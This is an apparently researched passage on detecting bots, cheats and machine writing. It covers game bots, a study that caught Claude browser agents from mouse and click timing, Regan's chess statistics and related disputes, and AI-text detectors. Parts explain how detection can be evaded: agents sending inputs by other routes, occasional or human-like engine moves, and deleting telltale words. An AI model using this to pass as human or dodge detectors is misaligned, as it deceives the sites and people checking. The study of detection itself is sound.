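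Cavilla and Hudson give a more basic reason for caution, which is that they played all the human runs themselves. They were not speedrunners, and each had personal habits, so the detector may have learned to separate "bot vs. researcher runs" rather than bots from people in general. Testing could not reveal this mistake, because the test set contained more runs by the same two researchers and the same bot. A detector that had learned only the pair's habits could have scored just as well, and then flagged another human player whose timing differed from theirs.

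A test on runs by many other people would settle the question. Inspecting the detector might also help, but Cavilla and Hudson could not work out which patterns it used, so a runner it flagged would have no specific feature to explain or dispute.

The perfect catch rate also does not show that the detector would catch other bots. This bot developed its input habits through trial and error, using rewards and no data from human play. A bot trained to imitate speedrunners' logs might share none of those habits.

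Świechowski and Ślęzak studied many more matches of a more complicated game, Tactical Troops. Two players take turns moving up to four soldiers each around a map with buildings, explosives and teleporters, and each soldier can choose from several weapons, gadgets and directions. The computer player combined hand-written priorities with a search through possible moves. Of the 93,195 matches they used, 89,667 were between two computer players, 2,190 between a person and a computer, and 1,338 between two people.

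An earlier detector used 20 summary figures for each match, such as the damage a player had dealt, and achieved an F1 score of 0.58. F1 combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of items deserving the label that receive it), and it reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The new detector looked at up to 250 successive states of a match, including maps of the obstacles and soldiers, and achieved 0.92. Most of the gain came from following the numerical measurements over time. A version using only those measurements scored 0.88, and one using only the maps scored 0.59. The comparison with 0.58 is loose because the researchers tested the earlier detector on a separate set of 200 matches.

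The score of 0.92 is an average over the two labels, and the detector did much better on bots than on people. It recognised human play 81% of the time and mistook the other 19% or so for a bot's, which is the error that would matter most to someone checking accusations. Precision for the human label was 87%. Recall of 81% and precision of 87% give an F1 of about 0.84 for people, so the F1 for bots must have been close to 1.

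Świechowski and Ślęzak argue that a game has to offer enough choices for people to be distinguishable from programs. Noughts and crosses has only a few legal moves, and good players make the same ones whether they are people or programs. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is a good strategy, so even a random program plays sensibly. Judges have had difficulty telling people from programs even in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. Świechowski and Ślęzak propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the harder it is to build a human-like player for a game, the easier it will be to detect one.

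On this view, a single Mario level with three buttons should be a hard case. Cavilla and Hudson's detector may have done well despite the simple game because it used 1,000 consecutive inputs, or because it had only two people to recognise.

### How inputs reach the program

Even a program that imitates human judgement perfectly may be detectable from how it delivers its inputs. When a person moves a mouse and clicks, the computer receives a stream of small movements, then a click whose duration varies slightly. Software can tell a web browser to click a button without producing the movements or the variation.

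In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues studied this with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, a standard tool for controlling browsers with code. The tasks included filling in forms, logging in and reading several pages. They compared these sessions with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and with statistical simulations of traditional bots.

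Of four detectors that had only the labels "human" and "bot", one classified 39.1% of the agents as human, two others missed 34.5% and 30.0%, and the fourth caught them all. With a third label, "agent", and training examples of it, three types of detector identified every agent in every test and never mislabelled a human or bot as one.

Two measurements, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in how long clicks lasted, were enough to find every agent. Playwright produced few mouse movements and clicks of almost identical length. The researchers had expected to need another sign, the agents' rhythm of pausing while the model reads a page and then acting in a burst, but the detector worked without it. When they made the agents' cursors follow paths recorded from real people, the detector still caught all 524 sessions, because the software produced clicks and scrolling in its usual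 way.

A detector that used a single measurement labeled every example an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but it was right about a third of the time, because a third of the examples were agents. Reporting only its detection rate would have made it look perfect.

The near-perfect results apply to one model and one method of controlling the browser. Choudhary and colleagues say that agents that send inputs by a different route would probably escape their detector. The human recordings came from mouse-only puzzles, whereas the agents also typed and scrolled, but detection of agents did not get worse when the researchers removed the measurements that depended on the type of task. They did not test people who browse in less common ways, such as with only a keyboard or with assistive software. These people might also produce few mouse movements.

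Delivery signs also show less than signs in behaviour. They can show that software sent the clicks, but a person may have written the script and made every decision. Machine inputs can also come through ordinary hardware. The circuit board that beat *Trimming the Herbs* was connected to the buttons of a genuine controller, so the console received its presses from the same device a human player would have used. For Trackmania, Clayton describes the Competition Patch, a program that saves information with each replay so that investigators can detect artificial inputs or a change in game speed. It has to be running during the race, so it cannot help with old records.

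### Comparing players with their own past

An investigator can compare a disputed run with the player's other runs. Wirtual and Donadigo did this by hand with Riolu's livestreams, and Schneider and colleagues tried to automate it in October 2026.

Their data came from DDraceNetwork, a free online platform game in which players swing through levels on a grappling hook. The game's servers recorded each player's movement keys, jumps, mouse buttons, cursor position and speed 50 times a second. The researchers took the 3,000 people with the most recorded play over about a year, used 1,000 of them to train a neural network, called PlayerEmbed, and held back another 1,000 to test it on people it had never seen. (They used the rest to monitor training.)

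The network turns 20 seconds of play into a list of 128 numbers. Training pushes lists from the same player closer together and lists from different players further apart. The researchers averaged the lists from part of each player's recorded play, then matched each new sample to the player with the most similar average. The new samples came from different sessions, so the network could not rely on features specific to one session.

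| | 20 seconds of play | Two minutes of play |
|---|---|---|
| Players the network had trained on | 79.0% correct | 95.0% correct |
| Players it had not seen in training | 62.1% correct | 87.9% correct |

The network had to pick each unseen player out of 2,000 people, so a random guess had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. Its accuracy depended heavily on the number of people in training. With only 100, it was 63.6% accurate on two minutes of play by unseen players. Traditional methods, which used hand-picked statistics such as how often a player switched direction, were at best 39.5% accurate on the 1,000 players they had trained on.

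These results suggest that input logs contain something like a personal style. If an account's recent play suddenly resembled a different player's, that would be a good reason to ask whether the owner had shared or lost the account. It would not be proof, because even with two minutes of play, the method misidentified the player in about one in eight samples from unseen players.

The method is less useful against bots because it always matches a run to the nearest known player, even if a program produced the run. An investigator could require a minimum level of resemblance, but Schneider and colleagues did not test how often this would reject honest players who were having a bad day or using a new mouse. They also did not test a program trained to imitate a particular player, which would be the hardest case for this kind of comparison.

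Cheating did show up when the researchers grouped players by similarity. Most players formed one large cluster, but four small groups of 20 to 30 players stood apart. When the researchers watched the gameplay, they found that two groups were using unusual settings that changed how the game recorded their inputs. The third played with a speed and precision far beyond human ability, and the fourth was the one with the snapping cursors, so both seemed to be using cheat software. The network had separated all four groups equally well, and a person had to work out which ones were cheating. Comparing these players only with their own earlier sessions might have revealed nothing, since anyone who had used the same cheat software all year would have matched their own past play.

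## Chess moves as evidence of computer help

Tournament chess players write down every move and websites store every online game, whereas investigators can study a video game player's timing only if someone recorded it. Chess moves have therefore served as evidence in rule disputes for longer than moves in any other game. Investigators can also run the chess program, or engine, that a cheat would probably have consulted. Engines are far stronger than people. In late 2023, *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* listed the engine Stockfish 16 at 3,544 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Magnus Carlsen was then the only person above 2,800. A player who is getting help from an engine should match its choices more often than usual.

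### Regan's method

Good players find many of an engine's moves by themselves, so a count of matches is weak evidence of cheating on its own. In 2006 Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik, his opponent for the world championship, of consulting an engine during bathroom trips. As proof, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, offered a comparison between Kramnik's moves and those of the engine Fritz. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a magazine profile, lists questions the comparison left open, including how long Fritz had spent on each move, how many moves were forced and how often elite players normally match an engine. The last of these is step 3 of the accuser's argument.

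The dispute drew in Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, the rank below grandmaster. His method works out how often a player of a given rating should match the engine, then measures how far the actual play departs from that:

1. A strong engine gives a value to each move the player could have made.
2. A formula, with settings that depend on the player's rating, turns those values into a probability for every legal move.
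3. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choice in each position gives the expected number of matches. The same probabilities show how much the number should vary by chance.
4. The z-score is the difference between observed and expected matches, divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation).

*Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, a set of Regan's slides, compares step 2 to rolling a 1,000-sided die once per position, with the legal moves painted on its faces and likelier moves on more of them. Real moves within a game are not quite independent, so Regan lowers his z-scores by 10–15%, according to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. He chose and checked this correction using millions of trials on resampled games.

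Before running this full test, Regan screens players with a simpler index based on how often their moves match the computer's and the size of their errors. The index is scaled like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an expected score of 50 for any rating and a standard deviation of 5. Regan's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022) labels 65 an amber alert and 75 a red one, but says that screening is not a formal statistical judgement. In the European Chess Union's *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (2025), he says that a score over 60 may justify a full test if there is also evidence of another kind.

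### A worked example

Suppose a player's rating implies a 55% chance of matching the engine on each move. Over 150 moves, the expected number of matches is 82.5, but the player makes 100. If the moves are independent, the standard deviation is √(150 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 6.1, so the player is about 2.9 standard deviations above expectation. An honest player would match the engine at least this often in about one of every 490 sets of 150 moves. How surprising that is depends on how many players the investigator has checked.

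Lowering the z-score by 10–15% to account for dependence gives 2.4 to 2.6, or odds of roughly 1 in 140 to 1 in 200. The difficulty of the positions matters too. If the player had an 80% chance of matching in half the positions and a 30% chance in the others, the expected total would still be 82.5, but the standard deviation would fall to 5.3. The uncorrected z-score would then be 3.3, or odds of about 1 in 2,200. This is why Regan needs a probability for each position, and why Danailov's overall comparison could not settle the question.

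The calculation also depends on the player's rating being accurate. A child who has improved quickly since her last few tournaments will play better than expected for her old rating, even without help.

### When a score counts under the rules

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) set two z-score thresholds in its *AC Regulations 2022* (2022). In over-the-board play, a case with no other evidence needed a score of 5.00, which an honest player would reach about once in 3.5 million attempts. With other evidence, a score of 2.50 or more could support the case. The 2.9 in the example could therefore have supported an accusation only alongside other evidence, and the largest correction for dependence would have lowered it below 2.50.

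FIDE has since archived those regulations. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect in November 2024, create a presumption of cheating when an approved statistical method gives a score above "the official Z-score threshold". The clause does not include the threshold's value. If FIDE then brings proceedings, the player has the burden of rebutting the presumption, according to the Czech translation, chess.cz's *Fair Play pravidla* (2025). Other evidence, such as video, expert opinion and circumstances, falls under the separate heading of a suspected violation (FIDE, 2024). A player who leaves a required microphone off in an online event may face a penalty, but that does not by itself create a presumption of cheating.

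Physical evidence can lead to a severe penalty without a statistical argument. Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* reports that FIDE's ethics commission revoked Shevchenko's grandmaster title and banned him for three years, with one year suspended, after he allegedly used a phone during play at the Spanish Team Championship.

### Occasional help

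Regan's test works best on players who copy an engine constantly. In one example, a player who matched the engine on every move would pass a z-score of 5 after 31 moves, or about one game. But some high-level players would need a machine's advice on only a move or two at a critical moment to win, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022).

Suppose the player in the example takes one engine move in each 30-move game, in a position where she would have found it 30% of the time anyway. This adds 0.7 matches per game on average. After five games she is 3.5 matches above expectation, or just over half a standard deviation. After 40 games she is only 1.6 standard deviations above, and she would need to cheat in about 380 games to reach a z-score of 5.

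*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) reached a similar result with a simulated cheat who consulted an engine only in the hardest positions. The detector added up evidence game by game and raised an alarm when the total reached a threshold that an honest player would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching.

| Engine moves per game, out of 40 | Chance of detection over 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
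| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

According to the paper, this limit applies to any method based only on move quality. A normal score is therefore weak evidence that a strong player had no help.

### Models that predict human moves

Regan's sign also relies on the help coming from a program that plays better than people. Maia, a neural network trained on human games from the website Lichess, instead predicts the move a person would make. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) explains that Maia, unlike a conventional engine, does not search through possible continuations. Maia chooses the same move as the human player more than half the time, although a position offers over 30 legal moves on average. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia also shares several human habits, such as a preference for captures and checks,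 but not the tendency to avoid backward moves.

A cheat who wants to win more games still needs a model that plays better than he does. Suppose he chooses one that raises his rate of engine matches from 55% to 60%, a rate that a somewhat stronger human might have. It would take about 2,500 moves for his z-score to reach 5, compared with 31 for someone copying every engine move. Meanwhile his rating would rise, and so would the number of matches expected under Regan's method. If he had used the model since opening his account, his match rate might never depart from the expected rate, because his rating would reflect the model's play from the start.

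*Chessformer* (2026) describes two later models: Maia-2, which adjusts to different skill levels, and Maia4All, which predicts a particular player's moves after seeing only a few games. Maia4All makes it harder to rely on comparisons with a player's past play, because a cheat might one day get suggested moves in his own style.

Investigators can use the same models. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) says they provide a baseline for judging whether play departs from what people in general, or this player in particular, would do. An engine move that almost nobody at the player's level would find should then be stronger evidence than one that everybody finds, which might help detect occasional cheating. But moves taken from the human-like model would fit the baseline almost by definition. The simulated cheat in *Chess Signatures of Play* borrowed engine-grade moves, so the detection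 rates in the table are probably too high for a cheat who borrows human-like ones.

### The Hans Niemann dispute

In September 2022 Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis and withdrew the next day. *Cheating at chess not again* (2022), on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, describes how Carlsen played one move and resigned without explanation when they met again online.

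The St. Louis organisers asked Regan to examine Niemann's recent play. According to TIME's *A Cheating Scandal Has Rocked the Chess World*, he found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating but did not exonerate him. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* reported the conclusion more strongly, saying that two years of games gave "no reason whatsoever to suspect him". It also said that Niemann had played about as accurately as expected and his opponents worse than usual, which would explain a surprising run of wins. However, Regan's test could easily have missed one or two engine moves in a game.

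In October Chess.com, the largest chess website, reported that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, the latest in 2020. The company said it had no concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated in over-the-board games. According to TIME, Regan largely endorsed the report. This is compatible with his earlier finding, because most of the online games were older than the ones he had examined for the organisers.

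Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com. A judge dismissed the case in June 2023 and the parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on the site again but stood by its report. Carlsen accepted that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their St. Louis game. FIDE's ethics commission later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation.

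### Kramnik's accusations

Kramnik won the 2006 match despite the accusations against him, and years later he began accusing others. From 2023 he posted statistics on social media about named players, mostly from Chess.com's weekly Titled Tuesday event, and used the phrase "Cheating Tuesdays". His targets included the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, who denied cheating. FIDE's Fair Play Commission said he relied on winning streaks, the accuracy of games and performance ratings (estimates of playing strength from results). In one post he highlighted a record of 66 wins, 7 losses and 5 draws in five hours.

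FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) describes how experts tested the claims. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found that their streaks fell within normal statistical variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Kramnik objected that he looked for "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks, but he had not fully disclosed his method and declined to answer the investigators' questions.

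The three-member disciplinary panel partly agreed with him, holding that the experts' report could not definitively prove an undisclosed method unreliable. But a majority ruled that an accusation can be unjustified without being false, and that a method nobody had scientifically validated was not an adequate basis for publicly linking named players with cheating. He could have reported his suspicions confidentially. The panel noted that the people who run other detection systems, including Regan, do not publish data about named individuals.

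On 3 July 2026 the panel unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing as a role model. By a majority it also found him guilty on six other charges, including reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating, and cleared him on three. It banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on several charges. He thought that publishing statistics was not in itself an accusation, much as Carlsen's withdrawal had not been, and that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion because top players had publicly complained about online cheating.

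Naroditsky had died the previous October, aged 29. Brown (2026), in *Chess federation suspends former world champion*, reports that he died of an abnormal heartbeat following an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission did not claim that the accusations caused his death. In his last livestream, Naroditsky said that whenever he started doing well, people assumed the worst.

Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

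## Signs of machine writing that readers look for

Regan's chess test begins with a calculation of how often an honest player would match an engine, but readers who suspect that a machine wrote a story have nothing comparable. They rely on their sense of how people and chatbots write, and usually explain a suspicion by pointing to signs in the text. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* is a long list of these signs, which volunteer editors compiled from thousands of machine-written passages on the site.

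### The signs

Readers commonly cite the following signs. The examples are invented.

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Em dashes | The bridge was closed — and nobody had told the drivers. |
| Favoured words | The festival showcases the town's vibrant musical heritage. |
| Groups of three | The course is practical, engaging and affordable. |
| "Not X but Y" | Gardening isn't just a hobby, it's a way of life. |
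| Inflated importance | The post office opened in 1962, marking a pivotal moment for the village. |
| A comment tacked on with an "-ing" verb | Trains stop here hourly, highlighting the station's role in the region. |
| Avoiding "is" | The hall serves as a concert venue. |
| Tidy endings | Despite these challenges, the club looks to the future with confidence. |

Names and quotations can also make readers suspicious. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) generated magazine-style articles and found that 63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah. One reader in the study distrusted an article because every expert in it spoke the same way.

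People write all of these things too. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading it can leave much stronger signs, such as "I hope this helps" at the end of an encyclopedia article, a blank where a person's name should go, or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Even these stronger signs don't always show whether a chatbot wrote the text. ChatGPT sometimes adds a tag with its own name to the links it supplies. Wikipedia's editors treat the tag as proof that someone used ChatGPT, but that person may only have asked it to find a source for a paragraph they wrote themselves.

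### Where the habits come from

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Wikipedia's editors argue that its output therefore drifts towards wording that fits the widest range of cases. For example, the collection has many sentences that praise famous people in general terms but few about the inventor of a particular train coupling, so the model may leave out the invention and call the inventor "a revolutionary titan of industry".

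Developers then train the model further, often on ratings of its answers. If raters slightly prefer answers that end with a neat conclusion, the model may learn to end nearly every answer that way. This is a plausible source of tidy endings, but the cause of any one habit is hard to prove. The explanation for em dashes is also uncertain. An October 2025 version of the guide, quoted on hsu.cy (2025), attributed them to training on novels, but a later version omits that explanation.

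Writing habits differ between models because developers train them differently. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models write stories, news and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the maker of each text and explain why. According to these explanations, OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms, Claude's writing is dryly witty and ends quietly, and Google's Gemini uses many adjectives and invents sources for its news articles. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. But the best three models named the right company for about 98% of texts from these three makers, so the styles must differ consistently.

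### Why one sign is not enough

Wikipedia's editors repeatedly warn against relying on a single sign. According to them, one or two words common in AI text may be a coincidence, but a recent edit full of them is among the strongest indications of AI use. Curly quotation marks are typical of ChatGPT, but Microsoft Word also produces them automatically. An earlier version of the editors' guide, quoted in FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025), told readers that "No one is taking your em-dashes away". The editors list perfect grammar and formal or "robotic" prose as ineffective signs.

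Several signs are stronger evidence than one only if they don't all come from the same human style. Suppose each of three signs occurs in 60% of machine texts and 20% of human ones. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that it is three times as common in machine texts. If the signs occur independently, finding all three gives a ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But if they always occur together, as they might in press officers' writing, the ratio for all three is still 3. A long list of signs in one essay can therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

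### How well readers do

Russell and colleagues tested nine freelancers, all native English speakers, on batches of 60 articles. Half of each batch came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. A model wrote the other half, using the titles, subtitles and approximate lengths of the human articles. The readers received no training or feedback.

Four of the nine readers did not use language models for writing. In the first batch, they flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is barely better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. They tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The other five often used models for work such as editing and copywriting. In the same batch, they flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones.

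These five then judged four more batches, with machine articles by Claude, by GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and by OpenAI's o1-pro, which supplied two batches. For the last batch, the researchers collected the readers' own lists of signs and told o1-pro to avoid them. Over all five batches the results were:

| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged in the reader's worst batch |
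|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |

The majority of the five experienced readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a machine-written one they judged human. Voting worked well partly because the readers looked for different things. Reader 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and so caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones, but the others outvoted this reader. Someone accused of using AI may be judged by a single reader, or by forum members who have read one another's comments, and neither is equivalent to five experienced readers judging separately.

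The majority mislabeled none of the 150 human articles, but a group with a true false positive rate of 2% would do the same about one time in 20. All the human articles were professionally edited journalism, so the result may not hold for writing by students or amateur novelists. The test also did not include human drafts that a model had polished.

The share of an expert's AI tags that are wrong depends on how many of the articles are machine-written. On average, the five readers in this study caught 87% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. At those rates, about 6% of their tags would be wrong if half the articles were machine-written, but about 37% if only a tenth were. Wikipedia's editors cite the study to warn that expert users of language models are right about 90% of the time, so an expert who tags ten pages has probably tagged one wrongly, but that estimate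 holds only for some shares of machine-written pages.

Other studies of ordinary readers mostly found results similar to those for the four who did not use models for writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a machine had written a self-description, and were right 50–52% of the time. It also cites work in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%, and readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave almost identical scores to news written by humans and by six models. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such studies, including one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine texts and 64% of human ones.

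*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports a small test that is the closest thing to a 2026 replication of the expert result. One informed reader judged 120 introductions to scientific papers, without knowing how many Claude had written, and got 108 right. The reader mistook six of Claude's introductions for human and six human ones for Claude's. This 90% accuracy is close to the average for the five frequent users, but a test with one reader cannot show how much readers vary.

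### Many texts and one text

A sign that is weak evidence of machine writing in one text can be strong evidence of it across a million texts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method used to estimate deaths in the Covid pandemic. The method compares the number of deaths with the number expected in a normal year, which shows how many extra people died but not which ones. Using more than 14 million abstracts (summaries of papers) from PubMed, a biomedical library, Kobak and colleagues compared how often words appeared with how often they would be expected to appear.

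The researchers extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared the prediction with the actual share. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. Combining 222 rarer words gave an excess of 11.1 points, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0. They concluded that authors had used language models on at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 150,000 papers a year. Earlier surges had mostly involved words for new subjects, such as "lockdown", while the 2024 surge consisted almost entirely of style words.

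A follow-up shows how little such a result may reveal about one author. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that 50% of abstracts from December 2025 contained the word "these", compared with 33% predicted from the earlier trend. Without language models, 67% would have lacked the word, but only 50% did. Even if unaided authors wrote every abstract without it, they could have written at most 0.50/0.67, or 75%, of all abstracts, so at least 25% must have involved a model.

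Holzwarth and colleagues used many words at once to estimate that 68% of abstracts were model-assisted. If that is right, "these" must appear in about 58% of model-assisted abstracts and 33% of unaided ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8. Finding the word in an abstract would not be a fair basis for accusing its author, because it would raise the probability of model assistance only from 68% to 79%. Its absence would lower the probability to 57%.

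Some words are much stronger evidence. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as the trend predicted, so the trend accounts for only about one in 28 of the abstracts that contained it. But people who had always liked the word would have written those abstracts, and they would look guilty every time they used it. The calculation also assumes that people had not started using "delves" more often after seeing it in machine text.

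### Why signs stop working

A sign's likelihood ratio falls if models use it less or people use it more. Suppose that 20% of machine texts and 5% of human ones contain a certain phrase, giving a ratio of 4. If developers cut the machine rate to 10% and the human rate rises to 8%, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the phrase is almost useless as evidence.

Models' writing habits change quickly. According to Wikipedia's editors, ChatGPT was notorious for using "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, but used it much less by 2025. Their list of words that GPT-4 favours has about 20 entries, including "tapestry" and "intricate", while their list for GPT-5 has only four. OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.1 use fewer em dashes. In Russell and colleagues' study, the frequent users had treated dashes as a sign of human writing, contrary to popular belief.

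A new version of a model can take on the style of another company's models. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 to its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot. But the best three models attributed nearly all texts by a later version, Kimi K3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think the likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output.

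Writers who say that editors wrongly accused them of using AI, like those in Johnston's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), have a reason to give up habits that look suspicious. Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026) studies how people's language changes when they avoid words associated with machines. As these words become rarer in human writing, they would become stronger evidence of AI use, but people who want to hide their AI use can delete them too.

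Other people pick up machine habits, sometimes without noticing. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues as some evidence that people have begun to copy language models' style when they speak. Speech is useful evidence because someone talking without a script cannot paste in a chatbot's sentence. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite research on writers who avoid words associated with these models, and say it is unclear whether copying or avoidance has the stronger effect. They believe both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by models, but admit that their prediction of unaided writing becomes less reliable each year.

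The web as a whole now contains more of the popular signs. Pew Research Center counted them in 490,000 English-language web pages:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Start of 2023 | Mid-2025 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Favoured words | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "Not X but Y" and similar | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

These counts cannot separate machine-written pages from human ones, so the slight fall in the last two rows might reflect newer models, more careful writers or both. Use of em dashes kept rising even after they had become widely known as a sign of machine writing.

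Outdated signs can still help with older texts. Wikipedia's editors keep a separate list of them, which includes telling readers that something is "important to note", a habit common in 2023. The phrase is weak evidence in an essay from 2026, because newer models use it much less and many people still use it.

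## Automatic text detectors and their measured errors

Readers can usually say which signs made them suspicious, but those signs go out of date as models change. Detectors weigh many more features of a text at once, and their makers can update them for each new model. Most detectors either calculate how predictable a text is to a language model or learn from examples of human and machine writing.

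### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by predicting the next word, so a detector can use one to calculate how probable each word of a finished text was. If a model wrote the text, most of the words should be fairly probable, because models pick unlikely words less often than people do.

Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a passage of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

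perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a sentence begins "On Monday the", and a model gives the next four words these invented probabilities:

| Next four words | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| train was late again | 0.05, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 7 |
| train was sulking again | 0.05, 0.4, 0.0001, 0.1 | 47 |

A perplexity of 7 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options at each word. A single odd word can raise the perplexity to 47.

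Burstiness is how much perplexity varies within a text. A person may write three plain sentences and then a strange one, whereas a model's text tends to vary less. The original version of GPTZero, a widely used commercial detector, relied on both perplexity and burstiness, according to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024). DetectGPT, an academic detector, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the original is clearly more probable than the copies.

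Emi and Spero, who founded GPTZero's rival Pangram, criticise these methods. A language model may have seen a famous document so often in training that it can predict every word, so a detector may flag the Declaration of Independence as machine-made. Calculating exact perplexity also requires access to the model that wrote the text, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not give. Plain human prose is predictable too, which makes some groups of writers more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

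### Training a classifier

The other method resembles spam filtering (Fortune, 2025). Engineers train a neural network on texts they know to be human-made or machine-made until it sorts them correctly. The network then classifies a new text by which group it resembles more.

What the network learns depends on its training examples. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the machine texts were school essays, it might only learn to tell reviews from essays. Pangram therefore trains on matched pairs. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told Patrick McKenzie in *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero* that if the collection contains, for example, a person's review of a Denny's, Pangram asks a model to review Denny's too.

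The 2024 report describes the whole procedure:

1. Collect human writing from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram had about 28 million documents, more than half of them reviews of products and businesses.
2. For a sample of these documents, have a language model write a counterpart on the same subject and of about the same length.
3. Train the network on the pairs.
4. Run the network on the rest of the human documents and collect some of those it wrongly flags.
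5. Have a model write counterparts to the wrongly flagged documents, add both versions to the training set, and train again. Repeat for as long as the results improve.

Steps 4 and 5 are included because most documents are too easy for the network to learn much from. With randomly chosen examples, performance levelled off at about 40,000 documents for each type of writing, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million documents in total. The wrongly flagged documents are the human writing that is hardest for the network to distinguish from a machine's.

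Emi and Spero tested the detector on about four million human documents kept out of training. Retraining cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. These documents were of the same types as the training documents, so the test measures performance on familiar kinds of writing. To test an unfamiliar kind, they trained a version without any email and ran it on emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, about 40 times the overall rate, although a table in the same report gives 0.00%. After they added most of the Enron emails to the training set, the detector made no errors on the 1,000 they had held back.

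Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness more closely in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of language, such as vocabulary and readability, using two public collections of human and machine texts. The classifiers did well on texts from the collection they had trained on, with an F1 score of 0.97 in one case, but much worse on other kinds of text and on text from other models. The most important features also differed between the two collections. Pangram's network is far larger and learns its own features from far more text, so it may not fail in the same way. Pudasaini and colleagues chose simple features so that they could see which ones led to each verdict. They note that large neural networks give little justification for their decisions.

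### What a percentage means

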